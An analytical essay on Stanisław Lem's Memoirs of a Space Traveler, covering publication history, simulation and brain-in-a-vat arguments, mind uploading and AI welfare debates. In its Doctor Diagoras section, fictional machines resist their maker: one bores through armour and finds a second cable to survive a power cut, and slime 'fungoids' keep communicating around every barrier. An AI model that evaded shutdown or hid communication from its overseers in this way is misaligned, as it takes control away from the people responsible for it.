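# Stanisław Lem's Memoirs of a Space Traveler and its stories of created minds

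## The book, its author and its inventors

*Memoirs of a Space Traveler* is a collection of nine comic and philosophical science-fiction pieces by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), which Harcourt Brace Jovanovich published in English in 1982. The narrator is Ijon Tichy, a veteran interstellar traveler who in these stories mostly stays on Earth and meets inventors. Several of them have built a "created mind", meaning a machine, a simulation or a copy of a living person that thinks or feels.

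Five of the stories concern created minds. Professor Corcoran and Professor Decantor, who appear in separate stories, keep minds in boxes. In "Doctor Diagoras" and "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", machines do things their makers did not intend, and "The Washing Machine Tragedy" is about when a machine counts as a person in law. The other four pieces are "The Eighteenth Voyage", about the making of the universe; two more encounters with inventors, Professor Zazul and the physicist Molteris; and "Let Us Save the Universe", an open letter from Tichy against cosmic tourism.

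Lem has a reputation for predicting much of the present. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's two main theoretical books, Majewski (2018) complains that admirers praise Lem's accurate predictions of technology although it is hard to tell what the praise means. Working that out requires knowing when Lem wrote each story, what he had read by then, and who could have read him.

### Medicine and cybernetics

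Lem grew up in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, the son of a throat specialist, and began to study medicine there under Soviet occupation in 1940. During the German occupation he worked as a mechanic and welder. He was Jewish and used false papers, and most of his family died in the Holocaust, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*. After the war he continued his medical studies in Kraków. The same entry credits him with a medical degree, but according to Lem.pl, his official site, he completed the course and then refused to sit the last examinations because the army was taking the new doctors and keeping them permanently.

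From 1948 to 1950 Lem was a junior assistant in a seminar on the study of science that the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski ran in Kraków. Choynowski wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books and received, among others, Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). Lem taught himself English by reading it with a dictionary, and later compared himself to Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs.

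Wiener, an American mathematician, used the word cybernetics for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The science grew out of wartime work on fast calculating devices for aiming guns. Wiener and the engineers, biologists and doctors he met with at Harvard noticed that some processes in such devices and in the human nervous system follow the same equations. The main one is feedback, in which a system registers the result of its last action and uses it to correct the next. In 1948 the British researcher W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a machine that imitated how a living body keeps itself stable when its surroundings change. If the same mathematics describes nerves and circuits, it is natural to ask whether a mind needs nerves at all, and Lem's inventors generally assume that it does not.

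For some years, an interest in cybernetics was risky in Poland. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw as late as 1955 called it "a reactionary pseudoscience". Lem hid it in his novel *The Magellan Nebula* under the invented name "mechaneuristics", but the panel deciding on publication recognized it. Within a few years of the "Polish October" of 1956, the political thaw after Stalinism, cybernetics was respectable and even fashionable. Lem benefited more than most. SF Encyclopedia counts seventeen books in the following dozen years, including *Solaris*, and nearly all the stories about Tichy's inventors date from the same period.

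Lem seems to have worked alone. Majewski finds no references to Polish cyberneticists in his books and places him outside their movement. That may partly be because few people have looked for connections. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), a presentation from the AGH technical university in Kraków, describes research on his later contacts with them as almost non-existent, and suggests that scholars may have just assumed he learned the subject from English and Russian authors.

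### Ijon Tichy and his visitors

Tichy predates the inventors. He first appeared in a literary weekly at the end of 1953. When a few of his adventures came out the next year in a collection of Lem's stories, Lem introduced them with a mock-scholarly preface by a Professor Tarantoga, who ranks Tichy with Baron Münchhausen, Lemuel Gulliver, Maître Alcofrybas and Pavel Masloboinikov. Alcofrybas is a pen-name of Rabelais. The last name puzzled Polish critics for decades. Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema*, credits a contributor to an internet forum with tracing it to Saltykov-Shchedrin's *The History of a Town*, a Russian satire of 1870 that came out in Polish the year before Tichy's first book. One of the town's governors has a faulty music box in place of a brain, yet clears up the tax arrears. The preface therefore linked Tichy to a book with a mechanical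 official before Lem had written any Tichy stories about thinking machines.

The critic Jerzy Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, points out that Münchhausen and Gulliver are an odd pairing. Münchhausen's lies are meant to amuse, whereas Gulliver's travels are allegory, and the Tichy stories are both comic and allegorical. This matters to anyone who wants to use them as forecasts, because their narrator descends from a famous liar, and an absurd detail may be a joke, a satire on Poland in the 1950s or a serious hypothesis, sometimes within one paragraph.

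In Polish the stories form two cycles. In the numbered Voyages, Tichy travels to other planets. In the second cycle, "From the Reminiscences of Ijon Tichy", strange people come to him. At the start of the first reminiscence, Tichy explains that he has always had peculiar visitors and will tell of one kind, the neglected inventors and scholars. He says he always drew them "like a magnet", though he does not know why. Many of them want money. Krywak (2006) collects descriptions of the inventors in *„Formuła Lymphatera” Stanisława Lema*. Corcoran is frighteningly thin, with huge glasses and a grey moustache that looks gnawed on one side. Decantor has red hair, a terrible squint and eyes of two colours. Diagoras could pass for a fitter or a butcher, except that his eyes are as sharp as a knife. Krywak reads their ugliness as a sign that each man's passion for discovery hides a low motive, whether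 fame, riches, power or the wish to equal the Creator.

Tichy quotes the inventors' speeches directly and comments as he goes. This lets Lem try out ideas by giving a bold thesis to a disagreeable man, having Tichy raise the obvious objections, and leaving the reader to decide whose argument is better. So nobody should quote Corcoran's opinions as Lem's without further evidence.

Krywak's article deals mainly with "Lymphater's Formula", a story later left out of the cycle. It appeared in 1961 under the "Reminiscences" heading but never carried that heading again. Lymphater too has built a mind, one far superior to any human's, but he is poor, shy and sincere, and he destroys his work because he fears what it means for mankind. Krywak observes that Tichy's other acquaintances never have such moral doubts.

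### Publication history

"The Twenty-fourth Voyage" is the oldest piece in the book. The weekly *Życie Literackie* first printed it as "The Twenty-third Voyage", in its issue of 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954. Wołk suspects that the number matched the year to hint that the story was topical. It became the twenty-fourth in the collection *Sezam* (1954), which three censors passed without objection. They saw it almost entirely as criticism of capitalism, mainly American, and classed it as reading for the young. Wołk finds this astonishing, given how plainly the story alludes to communist propaganda.

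The reminiscences came later. "Professor Corcoran" first appeared in 1961 in *Księga robotów* ("The Book of Robots"), according to the entry *I (Profesor Corcoran)* in BookBrainz, an online bibliography. *V*, an entry in a similar database, Author Wars, dates "The Washing Machine Tragedy" to 1963, in the collection *Noc księżycowa*. BookBrainz dates "Doctor Diagoras" to 1964, when it appeared in the volume that also contained the novel *The Invincible*. From 1966 Lem's publishers printed the reminiscences together with the Voyages as *Dzienniki gwiazdowe* (*The Star Diaries*). The expanded 1971 edition contained fourteen Voyages, five numbered reminiscences and three other pieces.

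The stories reached English readers in instalments. Michael Kandel's translation, *The Star Diaries* (1976), included twelve of the Voyages, and one of the loose pieces went into another collection a year later. Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek translated the remaining nine, and *The New Yorker* ran four of them before the book came out: the two Voyages, "The Washing Machine Tragedy" and "Let Us Save the Universe". Author Wars' *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* transcribes the publisher's note from the 1982 volume, which describes the book as in effect the second volume of *The Star Diaries*. The book's copyright page lists no earlier English printing of "Corcoran", "Decantor" or "Diagoras", but Jane Andelman's translation of "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" had appeared in 1970 in an anthology of science fiction from socialist countries.

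MIT Press reissued the book in 2020 with one addition, "Professor A. Dońda", a later Tichy story translated by Antonia Lloyd-Jones. Publishers Weekly's notice of this edition, *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (2020), gives 1957 as the year in which all the stories first appeared. This is wrong for every story about created minds whose first printing is on record. In 1957 *The Star Diaries* first came out as a separate book in Poland, with only eight Voyages and a few other tales. "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" had first appeared more than three years earlier, while "Corcoran" followed in 1961, "The Washing Machine Tragedy" in 1963 and "Diagoras" in 1964. The mistake is easy to make because Lem kept adding to one title for decades, but it gives him several years of priority that he did not have.

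### From victim to witness

Jarzębski returned to Tichy in *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries* (1986), an essay for a special Lem issue of *Science Fiction Studies*. He sees the presumptuousness of the intellect as the common theme of the whole cycle. In the early Voyages, the inhabitants of various planets presumptuously mistake their local opinions for general truths, and Tichy is the comic victim. In the reminiscences he is no longer a Münchhausen figure but a passive witness, mainly to "misunderstood geniuses of cybernetic technology". Lem broadly agrees, recalling on Lem.pl that the first stories were purely grotesque and that serious ideas joined them with time.

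Jarzębski argues that the stories about inventors lead to the idea that human beings can know themselves only by repeating the act of creation. The inventor builds a reality in his own image and cuts it off completely from the world he lives in. Looking at it from outside, he sees what his own situation might be.

This is a persuasive account of "Corcoran", which Jarzębski himself offers as the purest case, but it fits the rest of the book less well. "The Washing Machine Tragedy" has manufacturers and lawmakers where the other reminiscences have a lone creator, and "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" comes from the earlier phase, when Tichy was still touring foolish planets. Krywak judges the inventors much more harshly. He thinks they mostly copy in another material what nature has already made, repeat its mistakes, and harm themselves or others in the process. Both critics can be right, because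 Krywak is judging what the inventors want and Jarzębski what a reader may learn from them. But the difference affects how one reads the stories about created minds. Jarzębski treats the created mind mainly as a mirror for its maker, while Krywak directs attention to the damage, some of which falls on the created mind.

### The two theoretical books

Lem also argued about these matters directly in *Dialogs* (1957). Its speakers, Hylas and Philonous, are borrowed from George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that material things exist only in being perceived. In their discussion of cybernetics, they ask whether a person could be copied from an exact description, down to the atoms, whether someone could become immortal by transferring the workings of their brain to a machine, and what remains of free will. Lem then treats society as a system through which information flows,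 and attributes the troubles of socialist states to blockages in that flow. *Dialogs* mainly adds to the stories the problem of identity, or whether the copy would be the same person. Majewski thinks the book came too early to find readers in Poland, which had only just stopped condemning cybernetics.

*Summa Technologiae* (1964) is broader and more detached than *Dialogs*, which worries over a single copied individual. It surveys what technology might eventually do and discusses the engineering in general terms, including "intellectronics", the artificial heightening of intelligence, and "phantomatics", the production of illusory worlds that people could inhabit. Jarzębski singles out its challenge to people who declare that machines cannot think. Lem asks where they get their certainty, and what one should call an operation in a machine that yields the same results as thought.

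Jarzębski arranges the fiction in a logical sequence that starts with *Dialogs*. If a human being can be copied, then perhaps a machine can imitate a consciousness, as in "Decantor" and "Diagoras". The next step is a machine that contains a whole world with people in it, as in "Corcoran". Lem did not publish the stories in this order, since "Corcoran" appeared three years before "Diagoras". It also appeared three years before his treatise, the *Summa*, so it cannot illustrate a finished theory.

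### Three senses of "anticipation"

To say that Lem anticipated a later idea can mean three things. The weakest claim is that he wrote earlier, which publication dates can settle. A stronger claim is that he made the same argument, with the same premises and conclusion. Only a close comparison of the texts can show this, because a story and a later philosopher may use the same striking image for quite different purposes. The third claim, influence, is that later writers took the idea from him. It needs evidence such as a citation, an acknowledgement or at least a translation they could have read.

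In the *Summa* (1964), Lem proposed that human beings might take over their own evolution and redesign their bodies. A movement that Majewski calls posthumanism, which took shape in the United States in the 1980s, looked forward to human beings using technology to overcome their biological limits. The arguments overlap a good deal, and in his book Majewski finds the same hidden assumption in both, a confidence in human rationality. Yet he calls the similarities "accidental". The lack of an English translation supports him, since Joanna Zylinska's version of the *Summa* did not appear until 2013. It does not prove him right, because by the 1980s Lem had readers in many other languages, and ideas also spread through conversation.

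## Professor Corcoran and Professor Decantor: minds kept in boxes

Corcoran and Decantor are the inventors in the first two numbered reminiscences of *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (1982). Corcoran builds minds and gives each one a complete false world, while Decantor copies a real woman's mind and leaves it without one.

### Corcoran's chests

Corcoran is a cyberneticist who showed great promise before he insulted everyone in his profession. He meets Tichy at a conference, suddenly asks him what he thinks of ghosts, and invites him to his laboratory. A lawyer tells Tichy that Corcoran is a solipsist, someone who believes that only he exists, and that he is rude to people because he takes them for figures in a dream.

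Tichy recalls seeing twelve or fourteen iron chests in a vast, half-derelict building, each with a label like the chart on a hospital bed. Every chest contains an electronic brain which, according to Corcoran, generates consciousness on the same principle as a human one. Counterparts of the nerves that serve the eyes, ears, nose and skin connect each brain to a slowly turning drum in the corner, about three metres across. Tapes inside the drum carry electrical stimuli for the hundred or two hundred billion things that can happen to a person in an eventful life. The drum is a simulated world, in which the surroundings exist only as signals fed to a mind that takes them for reality.

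One chest believes it is a red-haired seventeen-year-old girl, in love with a young man who will ruin her life. Another is a scientist who has nearly completed a theory of gravitation and is going blind. A third is a priest who has stopped believing in his immortal soul.

Tichy is about to object that all this must run like a gramophone record, but Corcoran shouts him down. The tapes lie in parallel series. While a mind is passive, a selector picks among them at random. When the mind wants something, its wish helps steer the selection. If the scientist feels like leaving his garden to talk to someone, hundreds of microscopic collectors, with separate channels for the different senses, shift to another tape and start reading it. The person he then talks to is part of the recording and, unlike the chests, has no mind.

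Corcoran calls the chests Leibniz's monads in solid form. Leibniz held that the world consists of simple, mind-like substances that do not affect one another, and that each one's perceptions unfold according to a plan God made at the creation. The comparison fits the chests' isolation but not their supposed freedom. Corcoran insists that he has not fixed their lives in advance, yet he also knows that the scientist will go blind. Both can be true only if every path open to the scientist on the tapes leads to blindness.

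### What a mind can find out from inside

Corcoran's explanations amount to an argument in four steps:

1. A mind learns about its surroundings only through signals that reach it along its nerves.
2. The same signals produce the same experience, whatever sends them. If someone stimulated Tichy's olfactory nerve exactly as a carnation does, he would smell a carnation.
3. Whatever test a mind carries out, the result reaches it as more signals.
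4. So a mind that gets all its signals from a machine cannot discover this from inside.

Tichy asks how a chest can fail to notice that it is a chest. Corcoran replies that Tichy does not notice his own atoms either. When Tichy says he knows about atoms from physics, Corcoran answers that the scientist in the chest has physics too, along with a telescope and a laboratory full of instruments, all of them in the drum.

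René Descartes raised this worry in 1641, when he asked how he could know that an evil demon was not deceiving him about the whole external world. *Further Reading* (2007), an online copy of the bibliography from a 1981 anthology on the mind, describes the usual modern version, in which evil scientists keep a stolen brain in a vat and feed it false stimulation. Descartes asks his readers to imagine being the victim, while Lem puts them in the room with the deceiver and lets one of the victims work out the truth.

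This victim occupies a chest on a shelf of its own, and Corcoran calls him the madman of his world. He studies the world's lapses. He believes telepathy happens when wires from two chests touch. People foresee the future when a pick-up jumps to a tape whose events are not due for years, and they have déjà vu when the selector sticks. An ant in the works could set off a series of odd events. He concludes that he is an iron box in a dusty old laboratory and that other people are boxes too, and he will soon be in an asylum.

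The madman is right about himself, so the argument holds only for a machine that never goes wrong, and Corcoran admits that his does. But the madman's evidence is poor. People in an ordinary world also have déjà vu, and a brief slip of memory explains it without any drum. Someone who reasoned as he does would reach the same conclusion in a world where it was false, so his belief, though true, is hardly knowledge.

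Corcoran's doubts about his own world rest on the same kind of evidence, which is why he asked Tichy about ghosts. As a child he noticed that missing objects would turn up somewhere other than where he remembered leaving them, and he regards clairvoyance as a known fact that science cannot accommodate. This view was less eccentric in 1961 than it sounds now. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing had called the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, though later research has not supported that claim.

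### The maker on someone else's shelf

The madman also believes in a God, one who worked miracles while he was still naive and then learned that he must not interfere. When Corcoran asks what this God thinks, Tichy answers that this God thinks the same as the madman. The owner of the laboratory may himself be a chest that a cleverer maker built, and so on without end. Corcoran agrees and says goodbye. He built the chests to have this possibility in front of him. Jarzębski calls it a modern version of Berkeley's problem, except that Berkeley could count on a benevolent God.

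Corcoran's design, however, rules out an endless series. If he is himself a chest in a machine like his, then the chests he sees are stimuli on a tape, just like the scientist's telescope, and nobody is inside them, so he could not have created any minds. Tichy's hierarchy requires a simulated world where simulated electronics really operates and other people really think.

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how likely it is that we live in a simulation of that kind. His simulation argument assumes "substrate independence", the view that consciousness depends on the pattern of computation and not on biological matter. Bostrom (2016) explains in *Are you in a computer simulation?* that a technologically mature civilization could run astronomical numbers of simulations of its ancestors with a small part of its resources. At least one of three things must then be true: civilizations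 like ours almost always die out before they reach that stage, those that reach it have almost no interest in such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated.

The calculation is short. Let *p* be the share of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature one runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilization before maturity. The simulated share of all minds with experiences like ours is

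*f* = *pNH* / (*pNH* + *H*) = *pN* / (*pN* + 1).

If one civilization in a thousand reaches maturity and each of these runs a million simulations, *pN* is 1,000 and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. The share is small only if *pN* is small, which requires mature civilizations to be extremely rare or to run hardly any simulations.

The formula is flawed because *H* cancels out only if civilizations that run simulations have about as many early inhabitants as those that do not, as Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A patch for the simulation argument*. Suppose nine civilizations each have a thousand early inhabitants and run a hundred simulations of them, while a tenth has a trillion inhabitants and runs none. By the formula, almost 99 per cent of minds are simulated. A direct count gives 900,000 simulated minds against a trillion real ones, or less than one in a million. They offer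 two repairs. One is to assume that the early phase does not differ vastly in length between civilizations. The other is to compare observers only with minds in a similar position, using what the observers know about their own place in history.

If we count only Corcoran and the minds in his fourteen chests, fourteen of the fifteen minds, or 93 per cent, are simulated. If we add the roughly three billion people alive in 1961, the share falls to about one in 214 million. The first figure is right only for someone who thinks no one else has a mind, as the lawyer says Corcoran does. For anyone else, one eccentric with fourteen chests is no reason to expect to be in a chest. Lem shows that a maker could be in the same position as his creatures, but he doesn't estimate how many makers there are or how many minds they build, so we can't use the story to calculate the probability of being simulated.

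Lem was also not the first to write fiction about simulated people. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), published six years before "Corcoran", the inhabitants of a town wake up every morning on the same 15 June, because an advertising firm has copied them after their deaths and tests its campaigns on them. Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), published three years after "Corcoran", is about a simulated city of conscious people, built for market research. Its hero, who works on the project, discovers that his own world is a simulation too. "Corcoran" did not appear in English until 1982, and nothing suggests that Galouye knew it.

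### Are the chests deceived?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known version of the brain in a vat in 1981, to refute it. He argued that a word refers to something only if its users have the right causal connection with that thing. A brain that has always been in a vat has never interacted with vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the signals it receives. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false. By the same reasoning, Lem's madman is wrong to call himself an iron chest, because for him "iron" and "chest" refer to patterns on the tapes.

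This does little to undermine the madman's view. He can still think, correctly, that something beyond anything he has words for produces his world. Putnam also supposed that the vat and its machinery had come about by chance, so that nobody who knew the outside world was behind the signals. Corcoran does know the outside world, and he prepared the tapes to match it. The chests may therefore have a connection with real iron through him, much as people who have never seen an elephant can talk about elephants after watching a film.

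David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, also starts from what words refer to, and concludes that people in a simulation are mostly not deceived. Lipski (2025) applies this reasoning to the chests in *Metafizyka światów fantomatycznych Stanisława Lema*. Chalmers argues that living in a simulation from birth is equivalent to three things being true: beings outside our space and time created the physical world, physical processes consist of computation, and our minds lie outside this world but interact with it. Anyone who learned that these were true would have learned something surprising about what hands are made of, but would still have hands. For people who have always lived in a simulation, "water" refers to digital water, so they are telling the truth when they say "I am drinking water."

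Lipski finds that Corcoran's chests meet the conditions about creation and about minds. Lem says too little to show whether the tapes compute anything. If the chests' world consists of electrical impulses instead, that is another fact about what it is made of. Lipski concludes that Corcoran is wrong to call the world in the drum unreal.

He may credit the world recorded on the drum with too much reality. Chalmers counts virtual objects as real partly because they act on one another, as when a virtual stone breaks a virtual mirror. On a recording, the mirror breaks after the stone hits it, but the stone doesn't cause the break. The argument also does little to support beliefs about other people. Digital water may be real enough for whoever drinks it, and the red-haired girl is right about her garden, but the young man under her window feels nothing for her because there is nobody there, and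 so she is wrong about nearly everything that matters most to her.

### Decantor's crystal

Decantor calls on Tichy late one evening and announces that he has invented the soul. He wants money for a company that will sell immortality, and offers Tichy most of the shares and 45 per cent of the profits. He puts a packet about the size of a box of six cigars on the desk. Inside is a crystal in which he has reproduced his wife's brain, atom by atom, at one-fifteenth of its natural size. The crystal is an early fictional example of a mind upload, a copy of a person's brain processes running in another material. It does not react chemically or physically with anything and will outlast the sun.

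Decantor has deliberately left his wife's preserved mind without senses. He explains that even a mind that received news of the world only once a century would eventually need a memory the size of a continent, then of a planet, and the person would dissolve in it like a drop of blood in the sea. He concludes that a mind can last for ever only if it is cut off from the world. He says his wife can still think, imagine, hope and dream, but Tichy sees her as blind, deaf and paralysed for ever, unable to kill herself or even go mad.

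Decantor's case weakens Corcoran's first step a little. Signals may be necessary for knowing a world, but Decantor assumes that a mind can go on without them. Lem was less sure of this later. In "Non Serviam" (1971), which is about artificial people in a computer, a person who grows up alone never gets beyond rudimentary thought because it has nobody to talk to. Decantor's wife, by contrast, had a life before her mind was put in the crystal.

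Tichy objects that a copy of a living person would be only a copy. Decantor agrees, and says that a copy can continue a person's life only from the moment of death. His method destroys the brain it copies. Tichy realizes that Decantor has killed his own wife, but Decantor says he gave her eternal life.

Decantor's theory of identity is strange because he holds that the crystal becomes the woman only if she dies, even though the crystal would be exactly the same if she survived. Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) shows the difficulty with a case in which the original survives. Scientists keep the narrator's brain in a vat and build a computer that duplicates it, and he cannot tell which of them is controlling his body. If both continue him equally well, destroying one does not turn the other into something it was not before.

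Tichy persuades Decantor that nobody will buy his invention. People do not long for immortality, he says; they just do not want to die, and they want to go on living on Earth among those they love. Decantor, shaken for the first time, offers to add artificial eyes, though the mind would then no longer last forever. Tichy asks what they would see, and suggests the frozen Earth and the stars going out. When Decantor picks up the packet to leave, Tichy calls him back and gives him almost everything he owns for permission to destroy it. The crystal glows faintly blue in the dark until the first blow of the hammer. Decantor fills his pockets with banknotes and leaves.

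Whether the crystal was the wife or somebody new hardly affects Tichy's reasons for ending its imprisonment, since a new person would have been suffering just as much. He is concerned with its moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. He acts without proof, reasoning that if he let the packet go he would always feel guilty, even if he later became convinced that Decantor had cheated him.

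### What a maker owes

Earlier visitors to Corcoran's laboratory protested at his cruelty. Tichy at first defends him: Corcoran supplies only stimuli, as the world does for everybody, and what the minds in the chests feel about them is their own. But Corcoran, unlike the world, chose what to put on the tapes, including blindness and shipwreck. He also knows who is suffering and could step in. Tichy imagines that Corcoran climbs the stairs at night, tempted to save one life or one love, but never intervenes because he wants to be God, and the only God people know silently permits every crime.

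Lem returned to this idea in "Non Serviam", written as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb. Dobb practises "personetics", which produces thinking beings, "personoids", inside a computer, up to a thousand at a time, in a world made of mathematics. An imaginary Finnish philosopher calls it "the cruelest science man has ever created", a phrase Koczanowicz quotes in *Life As Simulacrum*. In a passage on the blog page *Personetics* (2005), Dobb lists his powers over the personoids: "I can liquidate them, divide them, multiply them". The reviewer thinks the cruelty begins when they ask where they came from and nobody answers, and does not consider it cruel to confine them to the machine, since their world feels boundless to them.

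The personoids' debates repeat human theology. One personoid reinvents Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safer bet. Another replies that a God who leaves his existence uncertain cannot fairly hold anyone fully accountable for disbelief. The personoids conclude that they owe their maker nothing, and Dobb agrees. Koczanowicz recounts that Dobb is embarrassed that their world must end when the university stops paying for the electricity.

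Lipski sees an inconsistency between the two works, because Corcoran calls his creatures' world an illusion while the reviewer in "Non Serviam" insists that the personoids' world really exists. Much of the difference comes from how the two worlds are built. Dobb's personoids help generate their world through their actions and argue with others who have minds, while each of Corcoran's creatures is alone.

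"Non Serviam" reached English-speaking philosophers before "Corcoran" did. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) reprinted it in their anthology *The Mind's I*, where three of the twenty-seven pieces are by Lem. They placed it directly after another of his stories, "The Seventh Sally", in a part called "Created Selves and Free Will". In "The Seventh Sally", an engineer builds a toy kingdom for a deposed tyrant to torment, and a friend convinces him that its tiny subjects really suffer if they behave in every way as if they do.

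Corcoran and Decantor never doubt that their creations feel. Developers of AI systems are not certain that theirs do, but a few have begun to act despite the doubt, as Tichy does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to keep every publicly released model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it did not promise to act on the answers. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats the model's moral status as an open question.

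Preserving a model differs from what Decantor did to his wife because stored weights compute nothing until someone runs them, whereas her mind in the crystal never stops thinking. The promise to preserve models addresses the worry that a retired model might have had an interest in continuing, which is closer to the case of Dobb's electricity bill.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that chatbots' statements about their feelings are poor evidence, because their makers trained them on human writing and they can imitate people who feel. He also thinks a quite alien form of consciousness could arise in machines without anyone recognizing it. Tichy also lacks good evidence, since he can observe only humming chests and a glowing crystal and has to rely on the word of two men he dislikes.

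The sceptics fall into two groups. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI" that there is no evidence of consciousness in present systems. He also argued that work on their welfare is premature and dangerous because it will encourage people to believe that AI is conscious and campaign for its rights. His argument is mainly about the effects on people, and would not help a system that did suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so that even a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing. That would undermine both Corcoran's chests and Bostrom's third alternative. It would also mean that Tichy gave up his fortune to put out the light in a crystal that probably had nobody in it.

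## Doctor Diagoras and the Twenty-fourth Voyage: machines that escape their makers' intentions

Corcoran controls the minds in his chests because he made the tapes. Doctor Diagoras, a cyberneticist who works alone on Crete, despises him for it. He thinks a machine that does only what its maker planned is no achievement, and he tries to build one that does something else. In "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", a people commission a machine that kills nearly all of them by doing what they asked.

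### Diagoras and obedience

Tichy learns of Diagoras from newspaper reports of a cybernetics congress, where Diagoras insulted the most distinguished scientists and smashed the microphone with his stick when the chairman stopped him from speaking. The reporters printed his insults but not his lecture. Tichy places an advertisement to find him, gets a curt reply and travels to a shuttered house about ninety kilometres from the legendary home of the Minotaur.

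Inside, a grandfather clock strikes eight, and then the voice of Diagoras's rival, Corcoran, curses him from inside the clock. Diagoras had needed to model a human brain as a preliminary exercise, so he chose Corcoran's on a whim and put the result in the clock. He calls copying the human brain plagiarism. He argues that nobody thinks of an atomic pile as a synthetic star or a dynamo as an artificial storm, so he sees no reason why a reasoning machine should be a synthetic human brain.

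Diagoras's main complaint is that cyberneticists demand obedience from everything they build, some of them without realizing it. He points out that nobody calls a disobedient dog out of order, but people do say this of a machine that departs from its program. If a machine extracted the roots of even numbers but refused to do odd ones, his colleagues would repair it, while Diagoras would see the beginnings of a will and try to make the machine more independent. He predicts that the Americans building the perceptron, an early learning machine and a forerunner of today's neural networks, will end up with an electric slave. When Tichy asks what he wants to build instead, Diagoras says he doesn't know.

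Diagoras keeps his early models in cages, behind double bars at the far end. One hurls itself at the bars as Tichy looks in. The first model, which understood less than an insect, left a scar the size of a palm on Diagoras's arm.

Next he locked 800 simple electronic blocks in an underground bunker and let them join up as they liked. The machine they formed could rebuild itself whenever it failed at a task it had set itself, and Diagoras deliberately avoided learning what those tasks were. One night the house shook, and he found the machine halfway into the wall, through 25 centimetres of warship armour and well into the concrete behind it. Cutting the power didn't stop it, because it had found a second cable. He threw in all his liquid oxygen, flasks included, and lowered a small robot on a rope to saw the machine up. He says that all his machines begin by trying to get free, and that he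 doesn't know why.

Diagoras's latest creations, which he calls fungoids, are two masses of slimy polymer in sealed copper cylinders in adjoining rooms. He started with a substance that changed to cancel any disturbance, and exposed it to heat, magnetic fields, radiation and patterned electric shocks. In time the slime could solve an equation he fed it as electrical pulses. Then it grew indifferent to everything he did short of threatening its existence, although his detectors showed it was busier than ever.

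Diagoras discovered that the two fungoids were taking turns emitting and receiving electromagnetic waves. When he screened the rooms, the activity rose, sank almost to nothing, and returned the next day as ultrasound through the walls and ceilings. He then stood the cylinders on cork. The fungoids grew to four times their size, and after some days the exchange resumed by a route he couldn't find. He moved one of them to the cellar for a week and then to a shed forty metres from the house, without effect. He also recorded the signals and played them back as forged telegrams, but got no response.

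While Diagoras explains all this, he keeps touching the lid of a cylinder, and Tichy notices that his fingers tremble very fast as they approach the metal. Diagoras tries the hand again, then the forearm, and concludes that he has been the subject of the experiment. He flies into a rage and Tichy leaves, unsure whether Diagoras is throwing him out of his house of his own free will. Almost a month later, electricians force the door and find the house deserted and all the equipment wrecked except two copper cylinders, which are undamaged and empty. Nobody sees Diagoras again.

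Tichy is not sure that the fungoids were using Diagoras to talk to each other, though plot summaries tend to state this as fact. He says that he and Diagoras may have talked each other into an illusion, and he declines to guess what the contents of the cylinders had to do with Diagoras's disappearance.

### What Diagoras can show

The story conflates three claims: that the fungoids have minds unlike ours, that Diagoras cannot read those minds, and that the fungoids use him. He has different evidence for each.

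Diagoras's evidence for an alien mind is the equation and the persistently restored contact, but he also supplies a rival explanation. He describes a wheeled robot, a cybernetic "tortoise", that carries a calculator and a device for checking how well the calculator is working. When a magnetic field in a room upsets the calculator, the tortoise rolls away as if it had felt the field, though it has no senses. When Tichy says that the machine in the bunker must have reasoned its way to the second cable, Diagoras replies that it sought electricity as a plant seeks light. By that standard, the fungoids may just be very good at cancelling disturbances, like Ashby's Homeostat, and his screens and cork may be further disturbances for them to cancel. He never explains why he credits the fungoids with thought but not the machine that nearly dug its way out of his cellar.

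He is right that he can't read the signals, but nobody can read noise either, so this doesn't show that they mean anything. He has a good argument that he couldn't read them even if they did. We ascribe feelings to others because they resemble us, which works fairly well for apes and dogs, badly for lizards, and not at all for ants. Teaching a fungoid to speak would not help, because human words for pleasure and fear refer to states that humans share. Lem left the same question open in *Solaris*, where, as Turing Church's *Strange consciousness* points out, the planet's living ocean may be a superintelligence or may only be metabolizing.

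The claim that the fungoids use Diagoras is the weakest, since it rests on a tremor that two men watch for a few moments. A vessel full of electrical activity might make anyone's muscles twitch, which would show that a signal enters his body but not that it reaches the other cylinder. His recorder also shows the exchange running day and night, and it is hard to see how he could carry it while asleep. Two similar systems that had once fallen into step might keep alternating for a while without contact. Diagoras could have tested his idea by going away for a week and checking the tape when he returned.

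The ending also has an ordinary explanation. A man who believes his life's work has made a tool of him may well smash his equipment and leave. But the intact cylinders fit this explanation badly, since one would expect him to smash those first.

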